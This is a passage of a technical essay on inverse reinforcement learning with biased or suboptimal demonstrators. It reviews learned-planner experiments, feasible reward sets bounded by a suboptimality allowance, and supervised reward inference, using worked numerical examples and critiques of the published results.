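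Some of the scores are hard to explain. Shah and colleagues write that assuming optimality does badly when the demonstrator has any noise, but the method that assumes it scored 86.7 on the noisy underconfident demonstrator and 7.0 on the noisy overconfident one. The paper does not discuss this difference. Approximation errors in the VIN are probably not the cause, because the exact planner's scores follow almost the same pattern.

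### What the known rewards added

Shah had expected Algorithm 1 to do much better than Algorithm 2, and he told Filan he was surprised by how little the known rewards helped.

Algorithm 1's average lead of 3 points comes entirely from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators. It scored 98.5 and 98.8 on these, while Algorithm 2 scored 75.8 and 77.0. On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 led by an average of 0.7 points. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because Algorithm 2 starts with a network trained on simulated optimal behaviour, a good starting point for most of these demonstrators. Algorithm 1 has to learn planning from the biased policies alone. It would be easy to give Algorithm 1 the same start, but Shah and colleagues report no such test.

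The hyperbolic discounters provide the best evidence that learning a systematic bias can improve the inferred rewards. Without noise, Algorithm 1 scored 91.1 on the naive demonstrator and 91.8 on the sophisticated one, more than 4 points above the VIN that assumes optimality. Algorithm 1 had no random noise to learn, so the gain presumably came from learning the bias. Hyperbolic behaviour may also be easier for a small VIN to learn, since Algorithm 1 scored only 86.9 on the optimal demonstrator.

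With noise, its lead over the VIN that assumes Boltzmann rationality was much larger, at 21 and 24 points. But hyperbolic discounting changes the amount of noise as well as the order of preferences. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 in four steps and another to the same reward in six. If γ is 0.9, the Q-values are 6.6 and 5.3, and the Boltzmann rule picks the quicker route 78 per cent of the time. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the values are 2 and 1.4, and that share falls to 64 per cent.

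A network trained on ordinary Boltzmann behaviour would predict the wrong amount of randomness for such a person, even if it ranked the two routes correctly. Some of Algorithm 1's lead may therefore come from learning the noise level rather than the bias. Researchers could separate the two effects by adjusting β so that the biased and unbiased demonstrators made equally random choices, but the paper does not include that comparison.

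Algorithm 1 also did better on the noisy demonstrators (92.5) than on the noise-free ones (86.6), although noise normally makes inference harder. This is probably because the observer sees complete policies, including the probability of each action. If a Boltzmann-rational person chooses one action 73 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent, the difference between the two actions' Q-values is the logarithm of that ratio, about 1. A noise-free policy shows only which action is best. With real people, an observer would have to watch many choices in the same situation to estimate these probabilities.

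A VIN's design suits overconfidence better than hyperbolic discounting, but Algorithm 1 did best on the hyperbolic demonstrators. On both overconfident demonstrators, it was 5 points worse than the matching fixed assumption. Evidently, a network that can represent a bias won't necessarily learn it well enough to improve the inferred rewards.

### Accurate predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues tested how much Algorithm 2 depends on the near-optimality assumption by removing the algorithm's first four lines and training the planner and rewards jointly without the near-optimal start. The average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. They also tried an alternating version, which trains the planner with the rewards fixed, then the rewards with the planner fixed, and repeats. It scored 85.0 with the near-optimal start and −3.9 without it.

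They also measured how well each inferred planner and reward function, used together, predicted the demonstrator's actions. For this test they kept the rewards in place and moved the walls. The results for the noise-free optimal demonstrator are:

| Method | Percent reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 98.1 | 25.7% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5 | 63.6% |
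| VIN, assumes optimal | 87.3 | 61.3% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 62.0% |
| Alternating, near-optimal start | 86.2 | 62.8% |
| Joint, no near-optimal start | 2.6 | 72.4% |
| Alternating, no near-optimal start | −4.2 | 63.0% |

Joint training without the near-optimal start learned nearly useless rewards, but it predicted all twelve demonstrators more accurately than any other method. Its accuracy averaged 69 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Algorithm 2. It could not have done this by memorising routes, because the walls had moved.

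These rewards could still be useful to the network that learned them. When the planner and the rewards train together from scratch, the numbers on the reward map could be a code that only this network can use, rather than a measure of how much the person wants each square. For example, the network might mark the best square with a 2 and a hazard with a 5, and learn to steer towards twos and away from fives. Its predictions would be good, but an exact planner would treat the same numbers as rewards and head for the hazard. Shah made a similar point to Filan, saying that the learned planner and reward together produce the right behaviour, but that the reward is basically arbitrary if anyone tries to optimise it.

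The near-zero scores also suggest that these runs found arbitrary reward functions, which the impossibility theorem allows to fit the behaviour, rather than the negative of the true reward. A machine that maximised the negative of the true reward would go to the worst square it could reach, and would score about as far below zero as a good method scores above it. The inversion would affect a whole run, because all the grids in a run share one planner. If the reported margins are standard errors, a single inverted run out of ten would produce a margin of about 9 points, but the paper reports 3.7.

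Oddly, however, the paper lists the same score, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators. Rewards inferred from twelve different sets of behaviour should give at least slightly different scores, as they did in the alternating version, where the scores ranged from −0.8 to −8.7. The evaluation or the table may have contained an error, or the inferred rewards may have hardly depended on the demonstrator. The alternating version still supports the main finding, because without the near-optimal start it too failed for every demonstrator.

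The exact planner had the opposite results, with the best rewards and the worst predictions. Its accuracy was 25.7 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues note that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. For instance, someone whose goal is up and to the right can start with either move. But every method faced the same ties, so they do not explain why the exact planner predicted actions so much less accurately than the others.

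A researcher working with real people would not know their true rewards, and might well choose between methods by testing each method's predictions on new tasks. In these experiments, a researcher who did so would have chosen joint training without the near-optimal start over every method that recovered useful rewards.

The choice between joint and alternating training matters much less. With the near-optimal start, joint training did better for ten of the twelve demonstrators. The exceptions were the noisy naive demonstrator (75.8 with joint training, 82.5 with alternating) and the noisy sophisticated one (77.0 with joint, 80.1 with alternating). Algorithm 1's scores show that a better planner can add more than 20 points for these two, so joint training did worst where there was most to gain from learning the planner.

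### Exact planning against learned planning

In their abstract, Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their main evidence is a test on the noise-free optimal demonstrator, where the exact log-sum-exp planner scored 98.1 and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9.

The paper's text gives Algorithm 2's score in this test as 86.2, but its full results list that figure for the alternating version. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as joint training, which scored 88.5. Using the network therefore lowered Algorithm 2's score by 9.6 points, rather than the 11.9 implied by the text.

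This test cannot measure the benefit of learning a bias, because the optimal demonstrator has none. The other noise-free demonstrators provide a fairer comparison, and their results support the claim. Replacing the VIN that assumes optimality with the exact planner added 9.2 points on average across all six, while replacing it with Algorithm 2 added 0.4 and Algorithm 1 added nothing. Even on the naive and sophisticated demonstrators, where Algorithm 1 gained most clearly from learning a bias, the exact planner did about 5 points better despite assuming they had no bias.

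The comparison reverses on the noisy demonstrators. The exact planner scored 48.1 and the VIN that also assumes optimality scored 47.4, so approximation lowered the score very little. Algorithm 2 scored 85.8 and Algorithm 1 scored 92.5. Over all twelve demonstrators, both learning algorithms did much better than the exact planner.

Assuming optimality is wrong for a noisy demonstrator, and the experiments did not include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. The VIN planner with that assumption scored 84.8. If exact planning raised this score by as much as it did for the optimal assumption on noise-free demonstrators, the result would be about 94, ahead of both learning algorithms. This is only a guess, because the improvement could differ. The results therefore show that, for noise-free demonstrators, approximating the planner lowers the score by more than learning the bias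 raises it. The same is plausible for noisy demonstrators but untested.

For the near future, Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what researchers already know about human biases. Better differentiable planners would recover some of the lost reward. But on the noise-free demonstrators, an exact planner that ignores bias already scores 95.8, so a perfect model of each demonstrator's planning could add at most about 4 points.

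### Finding the best square

There was so little to gain partly because of how percent reward works. A machine can collect most of the reward in one of these grids by going to the best square and staying there, so the score mostly depends on whether the inferred reward function identifies that square, as Shah explained to Filan. Smaller rewards also matter if they lie close to the route, and a nearer square may sometimes be a better destination than a distant one with a higher reward.

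Suppose a task lasts 20 steps, moves never slip, and two squares with rewards of 10 and 6 are each five steps from the start. A machine that goes to the 10-point square can collect its reward 16 times, for a total of 160. If the observer estimates the 6-point square's reward as 1 or −6, the machine still scores 100 per cent as long as its route avoids that square. If the observer ranks the 6-point square higher, the machine collects 96 and scores 60 per cent.

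Assuming optimality worked very well for noise-free demonstrators, and Shah and colleagues suggest a likely reason is that most of the simulated biases leave the best square easy to identify. If the demonstrator eventually reaches that square, the observer can tell where it is. With the exact planner, the score was 98.1 for the optimal demonstrator and between 96.1 and 98.9 for four of the five biased ones. The score for the underconfident demonstrator was slightly higher than for the optimal one.

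Myopia was the exception, at 87.5. A myopic demonstrator heads for nearby rewards and rarely has to choose between distant ones, so its behaviour contains less information about which is best. Algorithm 1 did no better, scoring 81.0, but it reached 95.6 when the myopic demonstrator was noisy and its action probabilities revealed more about the size of each reward.

The kind of error that a wrong model of bias is most likely to cause barely affects this measure. In the earlier example of the overconfident person who walks past a square with a reward of −10, an observer who assumes accurate planning infers a penalty below 5. A machine that uses this penalty also walks past the square, with an expected loss of 1 instead of the 0.5 it would lose by taking a detour. In a task where the best total is 160, that mistake lowers the score by 0.3 per cent. The same underestimate could do far more harm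 in a task where the machine had to cross the square repeatedly, or where the hazard was the main danger.

The 2019 results therefore show that a near-optimal start leads to rewards that usually identify the best square, but they provide much less evidence about whether the rest of the reward function is right. A better test of learning biases would use tasks where the biased demonstrators' mistakes lead an exact planner to the wrong destination. Comparing each square's inferred and true rewards on the same scale would also reveal errors that percent reward misses.

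Shah and colleagues used no human data, and they see tests with people on more realistic tasks as a later step. Collecting enough behaviour for such tests would be a serious obstacle. At least 98 of the 196 squares in each grid are open, so 8,000 complete policies cover at least 784,000 situations. A person making one choice per second for eight hours a day would need 27 days to choose once in each situation, and one choice would not be enough to estimate the probabilities of a noisy policy.

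## Near-optimality stated as a numerical bound

Algorithm 2 builds the near-optimality assumption into its starting weights, so a researcher cannot tell how suboptimal a demonstrator it allows for. The researcher can instead state the allowance as a number, ε, and keep every reward function under which the demonstrator's suboptimality gap is at most ε. This extends the approach in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which estimates all the reward functions compatible with an optimal demonstrator's behaviour and leaves the choice among them until later. Kim and colleagues apply the extended version to groups of demonstrators who may all be suboptimal.

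### Linear constraints on the reward

A policy's occupancy measure d(s,a) is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. On the earlier strip of five squares, with γ = 0.9, someone who steps right from square 4 and then stays on square 5 has an occupancy of 0.1 for the step and 0.9 for staying. The policy's return on a per-step scale is the sum of each share times its reward. Here it is 0.9, which is the discounted total, 9, multiplied by 1 − γ.

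On this scale, the suboptimality gap of a demonstrator with occupancy measure d is

gap(r,d) = max Σ d′(s,a) · r(s,a) − Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a)

where the maximum is over the occupancy measures d′ that some policy can achieve. The feasible reward set contains every reward function r with a gap of at most ε.

Checking each candidate reward by solving a planning problem would be slow, but linear constraints can do the same job. A reward function r belongs to the set if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

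v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · v(s′), for every s and a

(1 − γ) · Σ μ(s) · v(s) − Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a) ≤ ε

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The first constraint is the Bellman equation with an inequality, and it forces v(s) to be at least the optimal value of each state. The second requires the demonstrator's return to come within ε of the return that v promises. Standard software for linear programming can search over r and v together. The constraints contain no planner, so the researcher has to know how much the demonstrator loses at most, but not how they lose it.

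### A goal and a hazard

Suppose a task ends at either a goal worth +1 or a hazard worth −1, and a person reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time and the hazard 10 per cent. Their expected return is 0.8 and the best possible is 1, so the gap is 0.2. If the reward is inverted, their expected return is −0.8 and the best possible is still 1, so the gap is 1.8. Any bound ε from 0.2 up to but not including 1.8 keeps the true reward and excludes its inverse.

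The two gaps add up to 2, the difference between the best and worst returns. The gaps add up to this difference for any reward function, because inverting the function turns the worst policy into the best. So if a reward function's best and worst returns differ by more than 2ε, the set cannot contain both the function and its inverse.

The zero reward satisfies the bound for every ε, and small rewards are also hard to exclude. Dividing the inverted reward by ten reduces its gap to 0.18, so ε = 0.2 no longer excludes it. The bound is therefore of little use until the researcher fixes the scale of the rewards.

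Kim and colleagues set the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. In the example, the true reward is then 1 for the goal and 0 for the hazard. Its gap is 0.1 and the inverse reward's gap is 0.9, so setting ε to 0.1 excludes the inverse. But a constant reward of 0.5 for each outcome still meets the bound, and so does a reward of 0.45 for the goal and 0.55 for the hazard, which has a gap of 0.09. A machine that maximised this last reward would head for the hazard.

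This way of fixing the scale gives much less protection in larger tasks. Suppose there are 2,000 state-action pairs and the true reward puts its total of 1 on one of them. The rescaled inverse gives that pair zero and each of the other 1,999 about 0.0005. No policy can lose more than 0.0005 under this inverse reward, so a bound of ε = 0.1 does not rule it out, however well the demonstrator performs.

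A lower limit on the gap removes some of the uninformative rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set for a demonstrator whose gap lies in a known range. If the researcher knows that the person in the example loses at least 0.05, the constant reward is excluded because its gap is zero, but the reward of 0.45 and 0.55 remains feasible.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

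With several demonstrators, Kim and colleagues give each one a separate ε and keep only the rewards that satisfy every bound. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when the new demonstrator's gap exceeds their ε under at least one reward in the set.

Suppose there are three doors, with a prize of 1 behind door A and nothing behind B or C. One person opens A and B half the time each, and another opens A and C half the time each. Both have a gap of 0.5, so ε is 0.5 for each. The first person's behaviour alone cannot exclude a reward that puts the whole prize behind B, because the gap would again be 0.5. The second person's behaviour excludes that reward, because they never open B and their gap would be 1. The first person's behaviour likewise excludes a reward that puts the whole prize behind C.

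The more common approach is to look for the single reward function that makes everyone's actions most likely. Kim and colleagues compare their method with one version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that each demonstrator follows a rule similar to Boltzmann rationality. Suppose one person picks the better of two actions 99 per cent of the time and three others always pick the worse one. If β is 1 for everyone, the most likely reward function puts all the reward on the worse action. A feasible set handles this better if the researcher knows who is unreliable. Setting ε to 1 for the three means their constraints rule nothing out, so the good demonstrator alone determines the set.

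Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any surviving reward. Both assume that the declared bounds do not exclude any correct reward. The first applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The loss is then at most the total difference between that average's occupancy measure and the optimal one, plus the average ε. For the person who reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time, this gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while the actual maximum loss is 0.11.

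The second theorem does not require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. For every wrong reward under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ, it requires a demonstrator who meets two conditions. The demonstrator's gap under some correct reward must be within δ of their ε, and the optimal policy's lead over them must be larger under the wrong reward than under that correct one. Their gap under the wrong reward then exceeds ε, which excludes that reward. The loss is therefore at most δ.

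This condition always fails for a reward that makes the truly optimal policy the worst one, because under that reward the optimal policy scores no higher than any demonstrator's policy. In the three-door example, the rescaled inverse of the true reward is 0 for A and 0.5 for each of B and C. Both people have a gap of only 0.25 under this inverted reward, so it is not excluded. Varied demonstrators can exclude many wrong rewards, but the second theorem does not guarantee that they exclude an inverted reward whose loss is above δ.

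Including a demonstrator known to be optimal excludes the inverse more directly. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies one optimal expert, such as a professional racing driver, alongside others whose losses have known limits, such as trainees. In its simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁, which shows that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂. A weaker expert takes A₂ and is known to lose at most 0.5, so A₁ can be worth at most 0.5 more than A₂. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit removes a quarter of the reward pairs that the optimal expert's choice left open.

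A weaker expert adds information only by acting differently from the optimal one, and that information is more precise when the bound on the weaker expert's suboptimality is small. Using it also takes more data, especially if the weaker experts rarely choose some of their actions.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A machine still has to choose a reward to act on. For the person who reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time, with ε = 0.1 and rewards that add up to 1, the rewards that satisfy the bound range from one where the goal is worth 1 more than the hazard to one where the hazard is worth 0.11 more than the goal.

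Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the set of surviving rewards. In this example, the result is a policy that reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time and the hazard 10 per cent, as the demonstrator does. It loses at most 0.1 under any surviving reward, and no other policy can guarantee less. More generally, copying the demonstrator in the same task loses at most ε, because a reward is in the set only if the demonstrator's loss under it is at most ε. Minimising worst-case loss can therefore lead a machine to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes.

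Averaging over the surviving rewards is less cautious. If they all count equally in the example, the goal is worth 0.44 more than the hazard on average, so the machine always heads for the goal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that planning with the average reward minimises the average loss.

The average depends on which rewards the researcher counts. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before anyone observes any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli correct this by limiting the values that rewards lead to, rather than the rewards themselves. When they assume the demonstrator is optimal, the average is then 1 for each action the demonstrator takes in a visited state and 0 for every other action in that state.

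Armstrong and Mindermann paired the same reward with their greedy planner. This reward favours repeating the demonstrator's actions whatever they lead to. Lazzati and Metelli tested the average reward on a grid where the movement actions worked in reverse, and under the resulting policy the agent tried to replay the demonstrated actions.

Kim and colleagues instead pick the surviving reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse, such as acting at random. In the three-door example, the two people open A half the time on average, while a random chooser opens it a third of the time. Putting the whole reward behind A gives them the largest lead, and this is the correct reward. Under the inverted reward, they would do worse than the random chooser.

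The baseline therefore determines the sign in a case where the bounds did not. This requires the further normative assumption that the demonstrators do better than the baseline, which is usually plausible but fails on tasks where people reliably do worse than chance.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that each lead to another square. The optimal policy uses the best portals to reach a goal in the corner. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal. All of them ignored the portals they did not know and otherwise took the best route.

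The method received 100 walks of 40 steps from each demonstrator, with every ε set to 0.1. The score is the amount the truly optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
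| Each knows a single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the most impressive because none of those demonstrators was close to knowing all the portals, yet together they gave the feasible-set method nearly all the information it needed. Maximum entropy hardly improved.

However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero, since no policy loses anything under it. The baseline step steers the method away from constant rewards, but the results still cannot be compared with percent reward in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which measures what a machine collects by acting on the inferred reward. The grid has 2,000 combinations of state and action, so the bounds alone would not exclude the inverse of a reward concentrated at the goal. The good results come from using the bounds and the baseline together,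 and Kim and colleagues do not test them separately. They also fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator in the maximum entropy method, and a version that estimated each person's reliability might have done better.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on arithmetic questions that require a chain of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the model scored the correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool 70.2 per cent of the time on average with the feasible-set method, and 32.3 per cent with maximum entropy. A constant reward would give 50 per cent. The feasible-set method's result rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five.

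Here the baseline was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. This answer consisted entirely of the demonstrators' mistake, so it gave the feasible-set method information about the mistake that maximum entropy did not have. The theorems do not directly cover this experiment either, because training a neural network replaces the constraints with penalties, which lets the network partly violate the constraints.

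### Where ε comes from

Someone has to supply ε, and the demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal it without the true reward. Poiani and colleagues show that a researcher can sometimes calculate a limit from the type of mistake. If a person plans optimally but with the wrong discount factor γ′, for example, they lose at most

2 · |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ) · (1 − γ′))

in discounted total, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the limit is 1.8 out of a possible 10. With γ′ = 0.8 it is 10, which excludes nothing.

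The corresponding bound for wrong beliefs about transitions is even looser. For the earlier overconfident demonstrator, who thinks a step succeeds with probability 0.97 when the true probability is 0.8, the bound is 61. The demonstrator's actual loss may be tiny, but the bound has to hold for every reward function.

When no such calculation is available, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning ε by starting with a large value and lowering it while measuring how well the learned reward performs on validation data. This works if the researcher can recognise good performance without relying on the demonstrator's behaviour, for example by checking arithmetic answers.

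Setting ε too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, because it excludes the true reward without warning. The basic constraints never contradict each other to reveal the error, since a constant reward satisfies all of them. At ε = 0, for example, the person who reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time appears indifferent between the goal and the hazard, because only indifference makes both outcomes optimal. If ε is too high, the true reward stays in the set along with more wrong ones.

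A researcher who is unsure which bound to set can use the gap as a graded measure. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake has a gap of 0.01, while one that assigns them 0 and 1 has a gap of 1. Neither makes the muffin optimal, but the first is much closer to explaining the choice.

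Unlike initialisation, the bound states the assumption in units of reward, so other people can question or change it. It also guarantees that the true reward is in the set if ε is large enough. Algorithm 2 has neither advantage, but it needs no value for ε and tries to learn how the demonstrator plans, so it can, at least in principle, explain a mistake and correct for it.

A feasible set limits how much value the demonstrator's mistakes lose in total, but it doesn't identify the mistakes. In the earlier example, a person walks to work by route A every day, although A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 2. Their gap is 1 under the true reward and 0 if the values are swapped. An ε below 1 excludes the true reward and keeps the swapped one, and an ε of 1 or more keeps both, so no ε keeps the true reward without the swapped one.

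## Using tasks with known rewards instead

An experiment might show whether someone who walks to work by slow route A likes that route or has never tried faster route B, which no limit on the person's losses can show. Suppose a researcher offers the person $50 to arrive as early as possible. If they switch to route B, they probably knew it was faster and had a reason to prefer route A. If they still take route A, they probably don't know that B is faster. The offer creates a task for which the researcher knows the reward, or at least most of it, since someone who loves the view on route A might turn down the $50.

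### What known rewards settle

In the earlier model with two doors, behaviour alone could not distinguish a planner with θ = 1 and a preference for the left door of r = 2 from one with θ = −1 and r = −2. If the researcher placed the prizes and knows that r = 2, the choices determine θ. Someone who chooses the left door 88 per cent of the time must have θ = 1, and someone who chooses it 12 per cent of the time must have θ = −1.

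Suppose θ is −1, and the same person chooses the left door 12 per cent of the time from a second pair with unknown prizes. The observer calculates that r is 2 and correctly concludes that the person wants what is behind the left door but usually fails to choose it. An observer who assumed near-optimality would conclude that the person wants what is behind the right door. Knowing θ also determines the scale of the reward, which the near-optimality assumption leaves undetermined.

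Using tasks with known rewards doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies to observers who have only behaviour. The known rewards are a normative assumption in the form of data, because someone has to decide what the person wanted in those tasks. Shah and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that we often have strong prior beliefs about what people are trying to do, and can use them to judge how well people do it.

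### Where the data could come from

Shah told Filan that known rewards were unrealistic in practice but useful for building intuition. Filan thought them slightly less unrealistic than they seem, because economists can pay people in lottery tickets, which serve as units of known value. If each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, three tickets are worth exactly three times as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. Money lacks this property, since a second $100 may matter less to someone than the first. Filan noted that the method has a limit, because a person who already holds every ticket gains nothing from another.

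The person may also care about things other than the tickets. Suppose someone stops working on a puzzle early because they are tired. A researcher who counts only the tickets will record this as a planning mistake, and a planner trained on the data will predict the same mistake elsewhere. If the person instead misjudges small probabilities, the data are still useful, because the planner should learn that bias.

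Knowing part of the reward is sometimes enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that estimated people's driving skill using the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. It also cites studies that used known rewards to fit a few numbers in a model of the person, such as a rationality coefficient. Learning a whole planner takes much more data than that. Schwarzer and colleagues took the rewards for their own experiments from simulators, and they describe estimating rewards from occasional ratings, comparisons or facial expressions as an important open problem.

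### When people behave differently elsewhere

Tasks with known rewards help only if the person plans the same way when the reward is unknown. Suppose someone is overconfident in an experiment, where mistakes only lose them tickets, but plans accurately at home. At home, they take the detour from the earlier hazard example, which an accurate planner takes if the penalty is above 5. If we assume they are as overconfident as in the experiment, we will infer a penalty above 33.

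The learned θ can also have the wrong sign. For example, if misleading labels on the doors in the experiment cause the person to usually open the wrong one, the observer learns that θ is −1. At home the labels are accurate, and the person chooses the door they want 88 per cent of the time. The observer, still assuming that θ is −1, infers that they want the other door. Here the near-optimality assumption would have given the right answer.

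Researchers can partly test for this problem by collecting several kinds of known-reward task, training on some and checking the inferred rewards on the others. This could show that a person plans differently in mazes than in card games, for example, but not that they plan differently outside the laboratory. Nor can researchers run this check on the tasks of most interest, because nobody knows the rewards for those.

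### From behaviour straight to reward

Algorithm 1 uses known rewards to learn a planner, then searches for the reward that best explains each new policy. Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. Their method, supervised reward inference (SRI), trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour. They published a revised version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

Each training task comes with a set of recordings of the demonstrator, T₁ to T_N, and a list of states with their true rewards. Training looks for the networks f and g that minimise the expected squared error

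E[ (g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)) − R(S))² ]

Here S is a randomly chosen state and R(S) is its true reward. The network f summarises the recordings as a list of numbers, and g uses this summary to predict the reward of any state.

The labelled states don't have to appear in the recordings. The recordings only need to show which task the person has in mind, but the labelled states should cover everywhere the machine might later go. Even if a demonstrator never goes near a cliff, the researcher can label states at its edge.

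In the robot experiments, f has two parts. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns each recording into 100 numbers. A set transformer, which ignores the order of the recordings, then combines the results into a summary of 256 numbers. In g, a small network turns the state into another 100 numbers, and a final network combines these with the summary to predict the reward. The recordings contain observations but no actions. The design doesn't use planning, transition probabilities or the Bellman equation.

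After training, SRI needs only one pass through f to interpret a new task, while Algorithm 1 has to run gradient descent again.

### The best possible guess

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. As the number of training tasks grows, its predictions converge to the average reward given the observed behaviour. A policy that maximises the predicted reward then approaches the highest expected return possible with the same evidence.

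The network predicts the average because that minimises the squared error. Suppose that in the earlier corridor, with a treat worth +1 at one end and a hazard worth −1 at the other, people who walk left are heading for the treat in 90 per cent of the training tasks and for the hazard in the rest. After seeing someone walk left, the network should predict a reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at the left end. If people usually walked away from treats, so that the percentages were reversed, it should predict −0.8, which means the labels determine the sign of the prediction.

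Planning for the average reward is the best choice because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. Averaging the possible rewards before computing the return therefore gives the same result as averaging the returns. The loss from prediction errors is also bounded. If every predicted reward is within δ of the average, the resulting policy's expected return is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best achievable, which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01.

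The proof requires several assumptions:

- The sets of states, actions and network weights are compact, which roughly means bounded and including their boundaries, and returns are bounded.
- There is a common limit on how abruptly the network's predictions can change between similar inputs.
- The network can represent the average reward, and training finds the lowest possible loss.
- The labelled states cover the whole state space, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

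Nobody can check that training a large network has reached the lowest possible loss. The requirement about new tasks covers the rewards as well as the behaviour. Suppose people walk towards the treat 80 per cent of the time, and half of the training tasks have the treat on the left. The network learns that someone who walks left has an 80 per cent chance of wanting what is there. If only a tenth of the new tasks have the treat on the left, the correct figure is 31 per cent, even though people behave as before. A learned planner would still be right that people walk towards the treat 80 per cent of the time, and an observer could combine this with the new proportion to get the correct figure.

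The theorem also guarantees only what can be inferred from the behaviour. If people in the training tasks walk towards the treat and away from it equally often, the average reward at both ends is zero, however much data the researcher collects.

### Robots that point the wrong way

Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reach task, the arm must move its gripper to a goal. In the pick-place task, it must grasp an object and carry it to a goal. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. A separate reinforcement learning program then trained a policy on the predicted rewards. The score at each step is 1 at the goal and 0 at the starting distance from it. These scores are averaged over the episode, so even a perfect policy scores below 1.

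One kind of misleading demonstrator reached towards a point displaced from the goal, in the most extreme case the goal's mirror image on the other side of the table. In that case, a method that assumed the demonstrator was near-optimal would send the robot to the wrong side. SRI still learned nearly optimal policies because each wrong destination corresponded to a single goal. It did less well with demonstrators who moved at random much of the time, because their recordings contained less information about the goal.

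In the most striking test, the demonstrator in the pick-place task only gestured, reaching towards the goal without ever touching the object. SRI scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for a policy trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods scored zero or less, but they were not given any tasks with known rewards. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of using known rewards, but it doesn't show that SRI is the best way to use them.

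The network needed less information from the gestures than this result may suggest. Every pick-place task rewards the grasp and the carry by the same rules, and only the goal's position changes, whereas human goals vary in many more ways. The network learned the shared rules from the labels, so it only had to infer the goal's three coordinates from the gestures.

Another test measured how much data SRI needs. The demonstrator drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal. The arm could not always complete it, so the network couldn't find the centre by averaging the positions. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.96 on reach and 0.90 on pick-place.

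| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

On the reach task, having more varied tasks helped SRI more than having more labels. With 1,280 tasks and 100 labels each (128,000 labels), SRI scored 0.86. With 80 tasks and 10,000 labels each (800,000 labels), it scored 0.81. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could collect enough data for simple tasks by hand. SRI scored 0.78 with 32,000 labels, which would take one person about 44 hours at five seconds each, assuming they could put a number on each state.

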